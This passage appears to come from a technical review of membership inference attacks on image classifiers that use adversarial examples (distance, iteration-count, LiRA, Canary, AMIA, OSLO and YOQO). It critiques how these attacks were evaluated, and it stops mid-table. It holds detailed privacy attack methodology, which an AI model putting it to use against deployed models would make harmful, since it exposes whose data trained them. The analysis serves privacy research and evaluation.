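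Researchers have measured how hard a record is to perturb by the size of the perturbation, the change in the model's confidence on the way to the adversarial example, and the number of iterations the attack needs. These measures carry information about membership, but much of the largest reported improvement over the loss attack may come from a difference in how the researchers prepared the member and non-member images.

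### What the work can add to confidence

In a linear model, all three measures give the same information as confidence. The $\ell_\infty$ distance from a record to the decision boundary is $|z|/\|w\|_1$, the size of the logit divided by the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 3 in the earlier logistic example. The table compares two positive records, using PGD steps of 0.1.

| | Record A | Record B |
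|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Confidence | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.267 | 0.667 |
| Steps until the label flips | 3 | 7 |
| Fall in confidence up to the boundary | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Record B ranks as the more likely member in every row. Choquette-Choo and colleagues make this argument for $\ell_2$ distance and expect it to hold for neural networks, which are roughly linear close to the data. If it held exactly, an attacker who could see the confidence values would gain nothing by perturbing the record.

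The slope of a real network varies from place to place, so distance can differ from confidence. To a first approximation, the distance to the boundary with another class $j$ is

$$d \approx \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_j)\|_1}$$

Suppose the true class leads by 6 for two records, but the absolute slopes add up to 200 at one and 600 at the other. The distances are then 6/200 = 0.03 and 6/600 = 0.01. Distance is a better signal than confidence only if the sum of slopes also tends to differ between members and non-members.

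### Perturbation size

Del Grosso, Jalalzai and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Adversarial Examples to Quantify Membership Information Leakage*, call the size of the perturbation the adversarial distance. They run Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that adapts its own step size, and guess "member" if

$$\|x_\text{adv} - x\|_p \ge \tau$$

The attack needs the model's weights, but no shadow models or known members. The test used four publicly available CIFAR-100 classifiers, with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, and was repeated 20 times with a new draw of members. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, so random guessing scores 50. Modified entropy measures the model's uncertainty, taking the true label into account.

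| Signal | AlexNet | ResNet | ResNeXt | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 76.69 | 58.66 | 72.57 | 70.85 |
| Modified entropy | 77.11 | 59.10 | 76.87 | 74.21 |
| $\ell_\infty$ distance | 84.35 | 84.53 | 89.24 | 82.76 |
| $\ell_2$ distance | 76.89 | 70.86 | 72.47 | 68.00 |
| $\ell_1$ distance | 73.66 | 64.94 | 70.98 | 59.39 |

The $\ell_\infty$ distance beat the loss on every model, by 8 to 26 points. Most of that lead disappeared in the other two norms. The $\ell_2$ distance was clearly ahead of the loss only on ResNet, and the $\ell_1$ distance was behind the loss on the other three models.

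An attacker who already knew some members could do better on some models. One such attack trained on about 4,000 known members and used the outputs of the network's last two layers. It reached 99.17 on DenseNet but only 57.92 on AlexNet.

Del Grosso and colleagues point out a jump in the attack's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. They attribute the jump to a large group of records with a distance of zero, which the model misclassifies before the attack changes them. A threshold just above zero labels all of these records as non-members, which is correct for most of them. This rule is the gap attack, so part of the signal is the gap between training and test accuracy.

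However, misclassified records can't account for most of the result. In another test, on an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, 71% of test images fell below the best threshold, and a network that misclassified that many would be very poor. The loss attack also treats misclassified records as likely non-members, yet it was 57% accurate on this network, compared with 80% for the distance attack.

### What the distance measures when the budget is very large

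Del Grosso and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so every valid image was within the budget. They argue that the budget can be arbitrarily large because the attack tends to find the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. That is true of a minimum-norm attack, but Auto-PGD searches for the highest loss and does not favor small changes.

Auto-PGD's first step is twice the budget. With a budget of 1, this pushes every pixel with a nonzero gradient to black or white. For example, if the signs of the gradient are (+1, +1, −1) for the three grey pixels from the start of the report, (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), one step gives (1, 1, 0). The largest change, and therefore the $\ell_\infty$ distance, is 0.80, however close the boundary was. If the image also had a black pixel that the attack turned white, the distance would be 1. Later steps are smaller, but they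 bring a pixel back towards its original value only if this raises the loss.

Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, found evidence of this overshooting. They scaled down perturbations made with AutoAttack, the toolkit that contains Auto-PGD, and with the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), a minimum-norm method. The scaled-down AutoAttack perturbations were more likely than the FAB ones to fool a ResNet, which suggests that the original AutoAttack perturbations went well past the boundary. They recommend FAB for measuring the smallest perturbation.

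A large perturbation budget does little harm if the attack starts at the record, takes small steps and stops at the first wrong label, because the measured distance then depends mainly on where the decision boundary is.

### The effect of padding

Under Auto-PGD with a budget of 1, the $\ell_\infty$ distance may largely reflect whether an image has a pixel that can change from black to white, or the reverse. The members and non-members in the test probably differed in this respect. Jalalzai and colleagues reproduced the set-up and report that it used padded training images and unpadded test images. They compared results with and without padding and concluded that padding may help membership inference, especially attacks that make large changes to the image.

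Padding is a common way to vary training images. In the usual scheme for CIFAR, the program adds a black border four pixels wide and then cuts out a random square of the original size. Only one of the 9 × 9 = 81 possible squares contains none of the border, so about 98.8% of the resulting images have black pixels along at least one edge.

The published error rates fit this explanation well. Del Grosso and colleagues report the attack's balanced accuracy and false positive rate, from which the share of members flagged follows:

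$$\text{TPR} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1 + \text{FPR}$$

This gives 98.8% for ResNeXt and 98.9% for DenseNet. AlexNet and ResNet are lower, at 91.0% and 94.1%, possibly because the models misclassify some members, and misclassified images score zero regardless of their borders. The 20% to 33% of test images that the attack wrongly flagged could be those with a naturally black or white area.

The match could be a coincidence, and only a rerun with unpadded members would show whether it is. But padding would also explain why the lead shrinks in the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ norms, which depend on all the pixels rather than the one that changed most. A real attacker wouldn't have padding to help them, because the record they hold looks the same whether or not it was in the training set. The results are therefore weak evidence that distance is a better signal than loss.

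### Confidence along the path to the adversarial example

Jalalzai and colleagues propose measuring how the model's output changes between the record and its adversarial example. Their attack uses neither the loss nor the steps of PGD:

1. Find a nearby adversarial example $\tilde{x}$ with FAB.
2. Query the model at evenly spaced points on the straight line from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$.
3. Record the highest confidence value at each point.
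4. Add up the absolute changes between neighbouring points, and guess "member" if the total is above a threshold.

With $\gamma(t)$ for the highest confidence at a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, the total over $N$ intervals is

$$L_N = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left|\gamma\!\left(\tfrac{k}{N}\right) - \gamma\!\left(\tfrac{k-1}{N}\right)\right|$$

Suppose the confidence at four consecutive points is 0.98, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.52. The absolute changes between them total 0.46, which equals the first value minus the last because the confidence only falls. FAB stops close to the boundary, where the last value is often similar across records, so in this case the attack is almost the same as confidence thresholding. The total adds information only if the confidence rises as well as falls. For the values 0.80, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.52, the total is 0.58, although the first and last values differ by only 0.28.

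The attack rests on a conjecture that trained classifiers have local peaks of confidence around their training records. To test it, Jalalzai and colleagues trained a small network on synthetic data and gradually moved records towards another class. The distribution of confidence values changed sooner for training records than for new ones. This only partly supports distance attacks, because a higher peak puts the boundary further away but steeper sides bring it closer.

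They also claim that their rule covers the distance attack for any network whose output can change by at most $\lambda$ times the distance moved. In the proof, they treat this upper limit as an equality. If the confidence stays flat for part of the path, the distance grows but the total doesn't, so the two rules can rank records differently.

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, where both attacks used FAB examples, the path attack had an AUROC of 0.59 and the distance attack had 0.54. The distance attack was close to guessing even with padded training images, as expected if padding mainly helps attacks that overshoot. Jalalzai and colleagues didn't include plain confidence in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether following the path is worth the extra queries. Their results also depended on which set of pretrained weights they attacked.

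### Counting iterations

In *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025) count how many iterations an attack needs before the model misclassifies the record, and guess "member" if the count reaches a threshold. They call this method IMIA. The white-box version runs untargeted PGD from a random start for 50 steps, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 3/255 (about 0.0118) and a step size of 0.001. A pixel therefore needs 12 steps to go from its original value to the edge of its allowed range, and up to 24 to cross the whole range.

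In the 2025 version of their paper, Xue, Sun and colleagues mistakenly wrote that members need more iterations because they are closer to the decision boundary. The attack assumes that members are further from it, and Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed "closer" to "further" in the version published at AAAI, an AI conference.

They trained their own target models and attacked them with 3,000 members and 3,000 non-members at a time. The table gives the AUROC in per cent on CIFAR-100.

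| Signal | ResNet | ResNeXt | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 89.24 | 68.47 | 69.95 | 73.31 |
| Distance | 88.37 | 66.16 | 64.69 | 66.43 |
| Iterations | 96.12 | 69.31 | 71.47 | 73.41 |

The ResNet result is impressive but not typical. Xue and colleagues tested the same four architectures on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a smaller image collection, which makes 12 comparisons with the loss attack. The iteration count did better in ten of them, with a median lead of about 1.2 points, but led by more than three points in only three. The published margins of error come from redrawing the test images. They don't measure how much the results would change if Xue and colleagues retrained the target models, and that variation could easily account for a one-point lead.

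IMIA also has two black-box versions, one of which is for attackers who can see confidence values. That version uses SimBA, which tries small changes one at a time and keeps those that lower the probability of the true label. Counting SimBA's iterations beat modified entropy, which needs only one query, in 7 of 12 cases.

An attacker who sees only labels uses HopSkipJump. This attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the record, so the attacker can't count iterations until the first misclassification. Xue and colleagues instead count iterations until the adversarial example meets requirements that they don't specify. This count predicted membership better than the distance from the same attack in nine of 12 cases, but by more than one point in only three.

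IMIA's clearest advantage is that it needs little computation. One PGD run took 33 milliseconds per record on a VGG network, whereas training one shadow model took half an hour, long enough to test about 54,000 records with PGD. For this reason, Xue and colleagues compared IMIA only with attacks that need no shadow models, so their results don't show how much accuracy an attacker loses by not using shadow models.

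### Why the results for distance conflict

On CIFAR-100, Del Grosso and colleagues found that distance was far better than loss for inferring membership, but Xue and colleagues found that distance was worse on all four of their models, by 1 to 7 points. On CIFAR-10, Xue and colleagues' distance attack beat loss on three of the four.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Membership Inference Through Adversarial Robustness*, also found a weak signal. They ran Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack on each image, targeting nine or ten wrong labels, and took the smallest distance. On ordinary models, inference accuracy was 53.2% for Fashion-MNIST, 57.6% for CIFAR-10 and 52.0% for CIFAR-100.

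Zhang and colleagues then tried to widen the difference between members and non-members by changing the direction of the perturbation. They targeted a softer set of probabilities instead of complete confidence in the wrong label, and also divided the logits by a constant. The best of 16 settings raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 58.2%, but did little or nothing on the other two datasets. With only 2,000 test records, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and choosing the best setting on the same records inflates the result.

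Differences in the attack probably explain much of the conflict. Padding could have inflated Del Grosso and colleagues' $\ell_\infty$ result, and the random start may have weakened Xue and colleagues' distance measure. If Xue and colleagues' distances came from the PGD settings described above, the random start would have changed at least one of an image's 3,072 numbers by almost the full budget $\epsilon$, giving nearly every record an $\ell_\infty$ distance close to $\epsilon$ before the first step. The random start alone would also have moved an image by about 0.38 in the $\ell_2$ norm.

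This should affect the iteration count less. A small random perturbation usually changes a network's output very little, so PGD still needs about as many steps as it would starting from the record itself. This may be why counting iterations worked better than measuring distance in the white-box tests.

The target models differed as well. The loss attack on a CIFAR-100 ResNet had an AUROC of 58.66 in one study and 89.24 in the other, so the second network's loss alone leaked far more about its training data.

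Distance is more useful against robust models. On a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues reached 69.4% accuracy with the standard distance and 72.2% with the best setting, compared with 56.4% for confidence. Guessing "member" whenever the attack fails, without using distance, did almost as well as the best setting, at 71.4%. This is the gap attack applied to perturbed images, which Song and colleagues had already shown to work well on PGD-trained models.

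### Estimating the distance from labels alone

In a label-only attack, distance is valuable as a substitute for confidence, even if it contains no extra information. Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimate it with HopSkipJump:

1. Start from a random image that the model gives a different label.
2. Find a point on the decision boundary between that image and the record.
3. Query slightly altered copies and use their labels to estimate which way the boundary faces.
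4. Move to a boundary point closer to the record, and repeat until the query limit.

The distance is zero if the model already misclassifies the record, and the attacker sets the threshold using a shadow model. The table gives the accuracy of membership inference against a CIFAR-100 network trained on 30,000 images and an MNIST network trained on 1,000.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
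| Gap attack | 83.5% | 53.2% |
| Confidence values | 88.1% | 55.7% |
| Label-only distance | 88.0% | 57.8% |
| Distance and shifted images | 89.2% | 58.7% |

The last row combines distance with another label-only test, in which the attacker shifts the image by a pixel or two and checks whether the label changes. The label-only distance does about as well as confidence on CIFAR-100 and slightly better on MNIST. However, the gap attack alone accounts for much of this success. The CIFAR-100 network overfits so badly that the gap attack reaches 83.5% accuracy with one query, and the distance adds only 4.5 points.

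These attacks need many queries. On a CIFAR-10 network, the label-only attack needed about 2,500 queries to match a white-box attack that used Carlini and Wagner's method with about 2,000 queries. Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $0.25 per record, based on one commercial service's prices. They doubt that limiting queries would help, because an attacker can open several accounts.

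A simpler way to estimate a record's distance to the decision boundary is to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the record and count how often the label stays the same. For a linear model, the expected share is $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $d$ is the $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a record at distance $\sigma$ keeps its label 84% of the time, and one at $2\sigma$ keeps it 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, this attack beat the other label-only attacks when the attacker had fewer than 300 queries. With more queries, HopSkipJump gave more precise distances.

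Noise also works on data other than images. The attacker flips each yes-or-no feature with a small probability. With 10,000 queries per record, accuracy was 80.3% on the Texas hospital data, compared with 84.0% for an attack using confidence values and 73.9% for the gap attack. On census records it was 58.7%, no better than the gap attack.

Zheng Li and Yang Zhang independently developed a similar attack in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2021). According to Del Grosso and colleagues, it uses two query-based methods, HopSkipJump and QEBA, against models that Li and Zhang trained themselves. Del Grosso and colleagues consider their own white-box attack more powerful because it can use the gradient, but they note that the two are hard to compare directly because they target different models.

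### False positives and Rezaei and Liu's objection

In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), Shahbaz Rezaei and Xin Liu argued that the usual way of reporting membership inference results hides how often attacks wrongly flag non-members. CIFAR has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so always guessing "member" on the full set gives 83% accuracy and finds every member, but also flags every non-member. Rezaei and Liu examined several signals, including distance to the decision boundary and gradient size. They concluded that deep networks respond to training and test images in mostly similar ways, and that existing attacks couldn't combine high accuracy with a low false positive rate.

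Del Grosso and colleagues replied by testing the same pretrained models and repeating some of Rezaei and Liu's experiments, with different results. They concluded that membership inference is highly effective, with an accuracy above 82% on every model. Their results counter the claim about accuracy, subject to the doubt about padding, but not the claim about false positives, because their distance attack flagged between 20% and 33% of non-members as members.

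In the earlier example, a hospital trained a model on 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents. The ResNeXt version of the attack would flag about 988 members and 20,200 non-members, so fewer than one in 20 of the people flagged would be members.

A stricter threshold might do better, but none of these studies reports the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. Del Grosso, Jalalzai, Xue and their colleagues give the AUROC and accuracy, while Choquette-Choo, Zhang and their colleagues rely mainly on accuracy. Xue and colleagues also plot ROC curves, but on a linear scale, where a false positive rate of 0.1% is too close to the edge to read. The studies therefore show that members are harder to perturb on average, but not that an attacker can identify any particular member with confidence.

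Carlini and colleagues found that most earlier attacks did poorly at false positive rates of 0.1% or less, so good average results don't show that an attack works at those rates. Ties may make this problem worse for attacks that use iteration counts. A PGD run of 50 steps has only about 50 possible counts, and every record whose prediction hasn't changed after 50 steps gets the same score. If 2% of non-members were in that group, any threshold on the count that flagged members would also flag at least 2% of non-members.

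Watson, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, agree with Rezaei and Liu that high false positive rates make most attacks impractical, but they don't treat the problem as insoluble. They adjust each score for how hard the record is to classify, which significantly reduced the false positive rates of several attacks without lowering their accuracy.

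An attacker could apply the same idea to distance by comparing a record's distance on the target with its average distance on models that didn't train on it. Suppose one record has a distance of 0.030 on the target and an average of 0.029 on the other models, while a second has 0.012 and 0.004. The first is far from the boundary simply because it is an easy image. The second is closer to the boundary, so a single threshold would rank it as less likely to be a member, but its distance is three times as large on the target as on the other models, which is much better evidence of membership. However, this correction requires training other models, which removes the main practical advantage of these attacks.

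*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can be added to an existing attack to limit the expected share of non-members among the records it flags. With a limit of 10%, at most one flag in ten should be wrong on average. A distance attack could use such a method to limit false accusations, but if the distances of members and non-members overlap heavily, it would miss most members.

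## Examples crafted on the attacker's own models

An attacker who has trained shadow models to judge how easy a record is can also use them to design the query. The attacker trains some models with the record and some without it, then alters the record to make the two groups' outputs differ as much as possible, rather than to make the target model err. The attacker then sends the altered record to the target and checks which group's outputs the target's output resembles. All the gradients come from the attacker's own models, so black-box access to the target is enough.

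Most attacks of this kind build on the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which queries the target model with the unaltered record. The gain from altering the record is therefore the attack's improvement over LiRA when both use the same shadow models.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

LiRA tests two hypotheses about a single record: that the target trained on it, and that it didn't.

1. Train many shadow models on random halves of a dataset, so that each record is in half of the training sets. For any one record, the models that trained on it are its IN models and the rest are its OUT models.
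2. Query every shadow model with the record and rescale its confidence $p$ in the true label to $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the IN values and another to the OUT values.
4. Query the target, rescale its confidence in the same way, and divide the density under the IN distribution by the density under the OUT distribution:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_\text{in}, \sigma_\text{in}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_\text{out}, \sigma_\text{out}^2)}$$

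The attacker guesses "member" if $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold. Confidence values are rescaled because the raw values bunch up near 0 or 1, while the rescaled ones roughly follow a normal distribution. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding the true likelihood ratio catches the most members at any given false positive rate. LiRA only approximates that test, because it reduces each model to one number and assumes that these numbers are normally distributed.

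Suppose an attacker tests two images, and all four fitted distributions have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Unusual image | Easy image |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of OUT models | 2 | 6 |
| Mean of IN models | 5 | 7 |
| Target's confidence | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Rescaled confidence | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 27 | 1.5 |

The loss attack would rank the easy image as more likely to be a member, because the target is more confident about it. LiRA ranks the unusual image higher, because few models would reach 0.99 on it without training on it, while models not trained on the easy image are almost as confident about that image as the target is.

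This is the online version of LiRA. It needs IN models, so an attacker who receives a new record has to train new models. The offline version uses only OUT models, which the attacker trains in advance, and its score is the probability that an OUT model would be less confident than the target. In the example, the score is 0.995 for the unusual image and 0.82 for the easy one. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) points out that the names are confusing. Elsewhere in computer science, an "online" algorithm answers each request as it arrives, which is what the offline attacker does.

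Carlini and colleagues ran LiRA with 256 shadow models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.2% and 7.4% for the best earlier attacks they tested. On CIFAR-10, giving each record its own threshold raised the loss attack's rate from zero to 1.7%. Rescaling and fitting normal distributions raised it to 5.6%, and querying mirrored and shifted copies of the image raised it to 8.4%.

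The normal distributions help most at very low false positive rates. An attacker who counts how many of 256 OUT models are less confident than the target can't aim for a false positive rate below 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. A fitted curve can estimate lower rates, although those estimates depend on the tails being normal.

LiRA worked equally well when the shadow models and the target shared no training images, but less well at low false positive rates when their images came from different sources. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* notes that researchers still widely regard it as the best black-box attack at extremely low false positive rates.

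### Canary in a Coalmine

Carlini and colleagues also tested an older attack that queries the target with 100 noisy copies of the record, and found that it didn't help at low false positive rates. Wen, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Canary in a Coalmine*, optimize the perturbation instead. They call the altered record a canary. Their basic objective is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log f_{\theta_i^\text{in}}(x+\delta)_y \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log\left(1 - f_{\theta_i^\text{out}}(x+\delta)_y\right)$$

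The first term is small when the $n$ IN models are confident in the true label, and the second is small when the $m$ OUT models are not confident in it. Suppose the IN models give a clean image a confidence of 0.99 and the OUT models give it 0.95. The rescaled values are 4.6 and 2.9, a gap of 1.7. If the perturbation lowers the confidences to 0.95 and 0.40, the rescaled values become 2.9 and −0.4, and the gap doubles. The attacker then runs LiRA on the altered image, fitting new normal distributions to the shadow models' outputs on it.

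The perturbation can easily overfit the shadow models, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers to adjust and the attacker has only a few dozen shadow models. Wen and colleagues easily found perturbations that separated their IN and OUT shadow models perfectly but did no better than chance on held-out models. They reduced overfitting by starting the search at or very near the record, limiting the perturbation to a small budget, and using a random sample of only two IN and two OUT models at each step. The budget was 2 for CIFAR images and 6 for MNIST, presumably on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Raising it further on CIFAR-10 kept improving the objective on the shadow models but made the attack on the target worse.

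Like PGD, the method projects the perturbation back into an $\ell_\infty$ budget after every step, but it computes the steps with Adam, an optimizer that uses running averages of past gradients to set each coordinate's step. In the main experiments, Wen and colleagues replaced both logarithms with the logit of the true class, which they pushed in opposite directions on the two groups of models. This objective worked better than five others.

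The perturbation depends on which shadow models are randomly sampled, so the attacker makes ten canaries for each record and averages their scores. The table gives the share of members identified at a false positive rate of 1%. Both attacks use 64 shadow models and ten queries.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online LiRA | 17.84% | 53.92% | 3.95% |
| Online Canary | 21.98% | 56.83% | 5.23% |
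| Offline LiRA | 9.85% | 42.02% | 2.66% |
| Offline Canary | 12.60% | 44.78% | 3.06% |

The gains are consistent but modest. They come from the optimization, since random noise within the same budget left online LiRA's CIFAR-10 result unchanged at 17.87%. Having IN models matters more than canaries do, since online LiRA without canaries beats offline Canary by five points on CIFAR-10.

The offline comparison may overstate the canaries' advantage. Carlini and colleagues' offline score rises with the target's confidence. Wen and colleagues' printed formula subtracts a probability density from 1, so it would also give a high score when the target is unusually unsure about a record, which is a sign of non-membership. If their code follows the printed formula, the offline baseline was weaker than it should have been.

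### AMIA and E-AMIA

Ali, Qayyum and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks on DNNs using Adversarial Perturbations*, wanted the benefit of IN models without training new ones for each record. Their adversarial membership inference attack (AMIA) handles records in batches. In their experiments, the batch has 200 records:

1. Split the 200 records at random into two halves.
2. Train one shadow model on the attacker's own data plus the first half, and another on the same data plus the second half.
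3. Repeat this 50 times with new splits. Each record then has 50 IN models and 50 OUT models.
4. For each record, find the perturbation within a budget of 0.02 that minimizes the average of $\phi_\text{out}(x+\delta) - \phi_\text{in}(x+\delta)$, where each $\phi$ is the rescaled confidence of one group.
5. Send the perturbed record to the target and compute LiRA's likelihood ratio.

For step 4, Ali and colleagues use iterated FGSM, which is PGD without a random start, so AMIA is ordinary PGD with a new objective. The enhanced version, E-AMIA, differs only in the labels used to train the shadow models. The attacker first queries the target with their own data, then trains the shadow models on the labels it returns so that these models imitate the target more closely.

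The table gives the share of members identified at a false positive rate of 1%. The CIFAR-10 figures are calculated from running averages in the paper.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline LiRA | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| AMIA | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| E-AMIA | 4% | 8% | 12% |

Ali and colleagues argue that LiRA does well on CIFAR-10 because the target model overfits there, and that AMIA has the advantage on models that generalize better. Their MNIST network had 98.6% test accuracy, compared with 64.6% for the CIFAR-10 network.

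However, each result rests on very few records. About half of the 200 were non-members, so a false positive rate of 1% means wrongly flagging about one of them as a member. On MNIST, AMIA correctly identified about six members and LiRA about two, a difference that chance could easily produce. In one test with fewer shadow models, offline LiRA did surprisingly well on MNIST, but Ali and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result.

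The comparison also omits online LiRA, the most informative baseline. Ali and colleagues left it out because they calculated that it would need 10,000 shadow models. They assumed new models for every record, whereas Carlini and colleagues share one set of models among all records, much as AMIA does. Ali and colleagues could have run online LiRA with AMIA's own 100 models and no further training. Without that test, it isn't clear how much of AMIA's advantage comes from the perturbation and how much from having IN models. Wen and colleagues made this comparison on MNIST, and their canaries added only 1.3 points.

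Ali and colleagues write that a true positive rate of 8% at a false positive rate of 1% means identifying 8% of members "with 99% confidence". This confuses the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. If half the candidates are members, AMIA's true positive rate of 6% gives six correct flags for every wrong one, so about 86% of flags are correct. In the earlier hospital example, AMIA would flag 60 members and 990 non-members, so about 6% of those flagged would be members. At LiRA's MNIST rate, the attacker would flag 20 members and the same 990 non-members.

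### OSLO

LiRA, Canary and AMIA all need the target's confidence values. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack on targets that return only a label. The attack, whose name stands for "one-shot label-only", sends a single query for each record.

In OSLO, the attacker trains every shadow model on data that excludes the record, so the attack uses no IN models. The attacker then divides the shadow models into source models, which supply the gradients, and validation models, which determine the size of the perturbation.

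1. Start with a budget of 1/255 and take gradient steps that raise the source models' loss on the true label, clipping the result to the budget.
2. After each step, check the validation models' confidence in the true label, and stop once it falls below a threshold $\tau$.
3. If it stays above $\tau$, raise the budget by 1/255 and continue, up to a limit of 80/255.
4. Send the result to the target, and guess "member" if the target still gives the true label.

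A perturbation that fools models not trained on a record should also fool the target model, unless the target was trained on that record. Suppose the validation models are fooled by a perturbation of 6/255 on image A and 20/255 on image B. The target was trained on A, which raises the perturbation needed there to 9/255, but not on B, which still needs 20/255. An attack that compares these distances would wrongly rank B as the likelier member. OSLO tests each image at the perturbation that fools the validation models. The target still labels A correctly at 6/255 but mislabels B at 20/255, so OSLO identifies A as the member.

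Peng and colleagues found that stopping as soon as the validation models change their label is stopping too early. The table gives the results for a CIFAR-10 ResNet.

| Stopping rule | Members flagged | Non-members flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes | 61.0% | 30.8% |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 13.1% | 3.0% |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| $\tau = 0.001$ | 5.0% | 0.2% |

A lower $\tau$ produces a larger perturbation. More members then fool the target, but so does an even larger proportion of the non-members that would otherwise not fool it. To choose $\tau$ for a particular false positive rate, the attacker needs a small set of known non-members. For a rate of 5%, they pick the $\tau$ at which 95% of the perturbed non-members fool the target.

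OSLO's best-known result is a precision of 96.2% on CIFAR-10, meaning that 96.2% of the records it flagged were members. Boundary attacks based on HopSkipJump and QEBA, which used about 6,000 queries per record, reached at most 64.5% and 71.4%. But OSLO's recall was only 5%, meaning that it flagged only 5% of the members. The test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so OSLO flagged about 50 members and two non-members. One more wrong flag would have lowered its precision to about 94%. In the hospital example, the same rates would give 50 correct flags and about 200 wrong ones.

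Recall was higher on CIFAR-100, where OSLO identified 44.7% of members with 92.0% precision. On a dataset of house numbers, it identified 9% of members with 90.9% precision. At a false positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-100, OSLO identified 6.7% of members, compared with 0.3% for the best other label-only attack.

Most of this success seems to come from fitting the perturbation to each record. When Peng and colleagues removed the validation models and gave every CIFAR-10 image a budget of 8/255, the attack flagged 20.1% of members and 13% of non-members. They tried six methods of computing the perturbation and found little difference between them. The six included variants of iterated FGSM that add momentum, random transformations of the image or averaging over shifted copies. These variants belong to the same family as PGD, but OSLO's growing budget and early stopping make it closer in purpose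 to a minimum-norm attack.

### One query with IN models

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Query Once*, also use one query and one label, but they train IN models. Their attack, YOQO, searches for an input that the IN models assign to the true class and the OUT models assign to the nearest wrong class. With $l'_i$ for the wrong class that OUT model $i$ finds most probable on the original record, the objective is

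$$\min_{x'}\; \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f_{\theta_i^\text{out}}(x'), l'_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f_{\theta_i^\text{in}}(x'), y)$$

The constant $\alpha$ balances the two requirements. YOQO uses gradient descent without a projection, so it isn't PGD. The offline version drops the IN models and adds a penalty on the squared distance from the record, in the hope that a model trained on the record will still classify a nearby input correctly.

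Against a network trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, online YOQO was 81.65% accurate and the offline version 79.19%. A boundary attack with more than 20,000 queries reached 81.38%, and the gap attack reached 67.85%. The network overfitted heavily, so all these figures are higher than they would be for a well-trained model.

Wu and colleagues don't report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, because they argue that one label leaves no threshold to adjust. Peng and colleagues accept this as a reason for excluding YOQO from their comparison. Yet OSLO also receives just one label, and it controls the false positive rate by changing the query. YOQO could probably do the same to some extent, since a larger $\alpha$ raised precision and lowered recall in Wu and colleagues' tests.

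### When a perturbation transfers to the target

All these attacks depend on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made on one model to affect others. Ordinary attackers want a perturbation that fools every model, but this would be useless for membership inference because the target would misclassify members and non-members alike. Membership inference requires transferring the difference between models that trained on the record and models that didn't, which is a much smaller effect.

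Wen and colleagues suggest that transfer works best for architectures that learn similar decision boundaries each time they are trained. Their online results on CIFAR-10 broadly support this. Canaries added 4.1 points for a wide ResNet and 2.3 for a ResNet-18, both of which have relatively reproducible boundaries, but only about 0.4 for a VGG network and a ConvMixer. The offline gains don't follow this order, since the largest was for the VGG network.

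The attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture. Peng and colleagues deliberately excluded the target's architecture from their shadow models, and precision stayed above 95% even when the training algorithms also differed. Ali and colleagues reused perturbations made for one target on ten other networks trained on the same dataset. At low false positive rates, AMIA identified more members than offline LiRA on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, including on networks trained with differential privacy, but fewer on CIFAR-10.

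A mismatch in robustness harms the attack far more. When Peng and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model using ordinary shadow models, OSLO flagged 95.6% of members and 52.7% of non-members. The perturbations were large enough to fool ordinary models but too small to fool a robust one, so the target's correct predictions revealed little about membership. With adversarially trained shadow models, OSLO flagged 15.7% of members and 0.7% of non-members. That is about twice as many members as on the ordinary model at a similar false positive rate, which fits the earlier evidence that adversarial training increases leakage. The attacker therefore has to know or guess that the target is robust, and adversarially train several shadow models.

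### Costs and later attacks

The table compares the main experiments. The models in the second column are the attacker's own.

| Attack | Models | IN models | Queries per record | Target returns | Optimizer |
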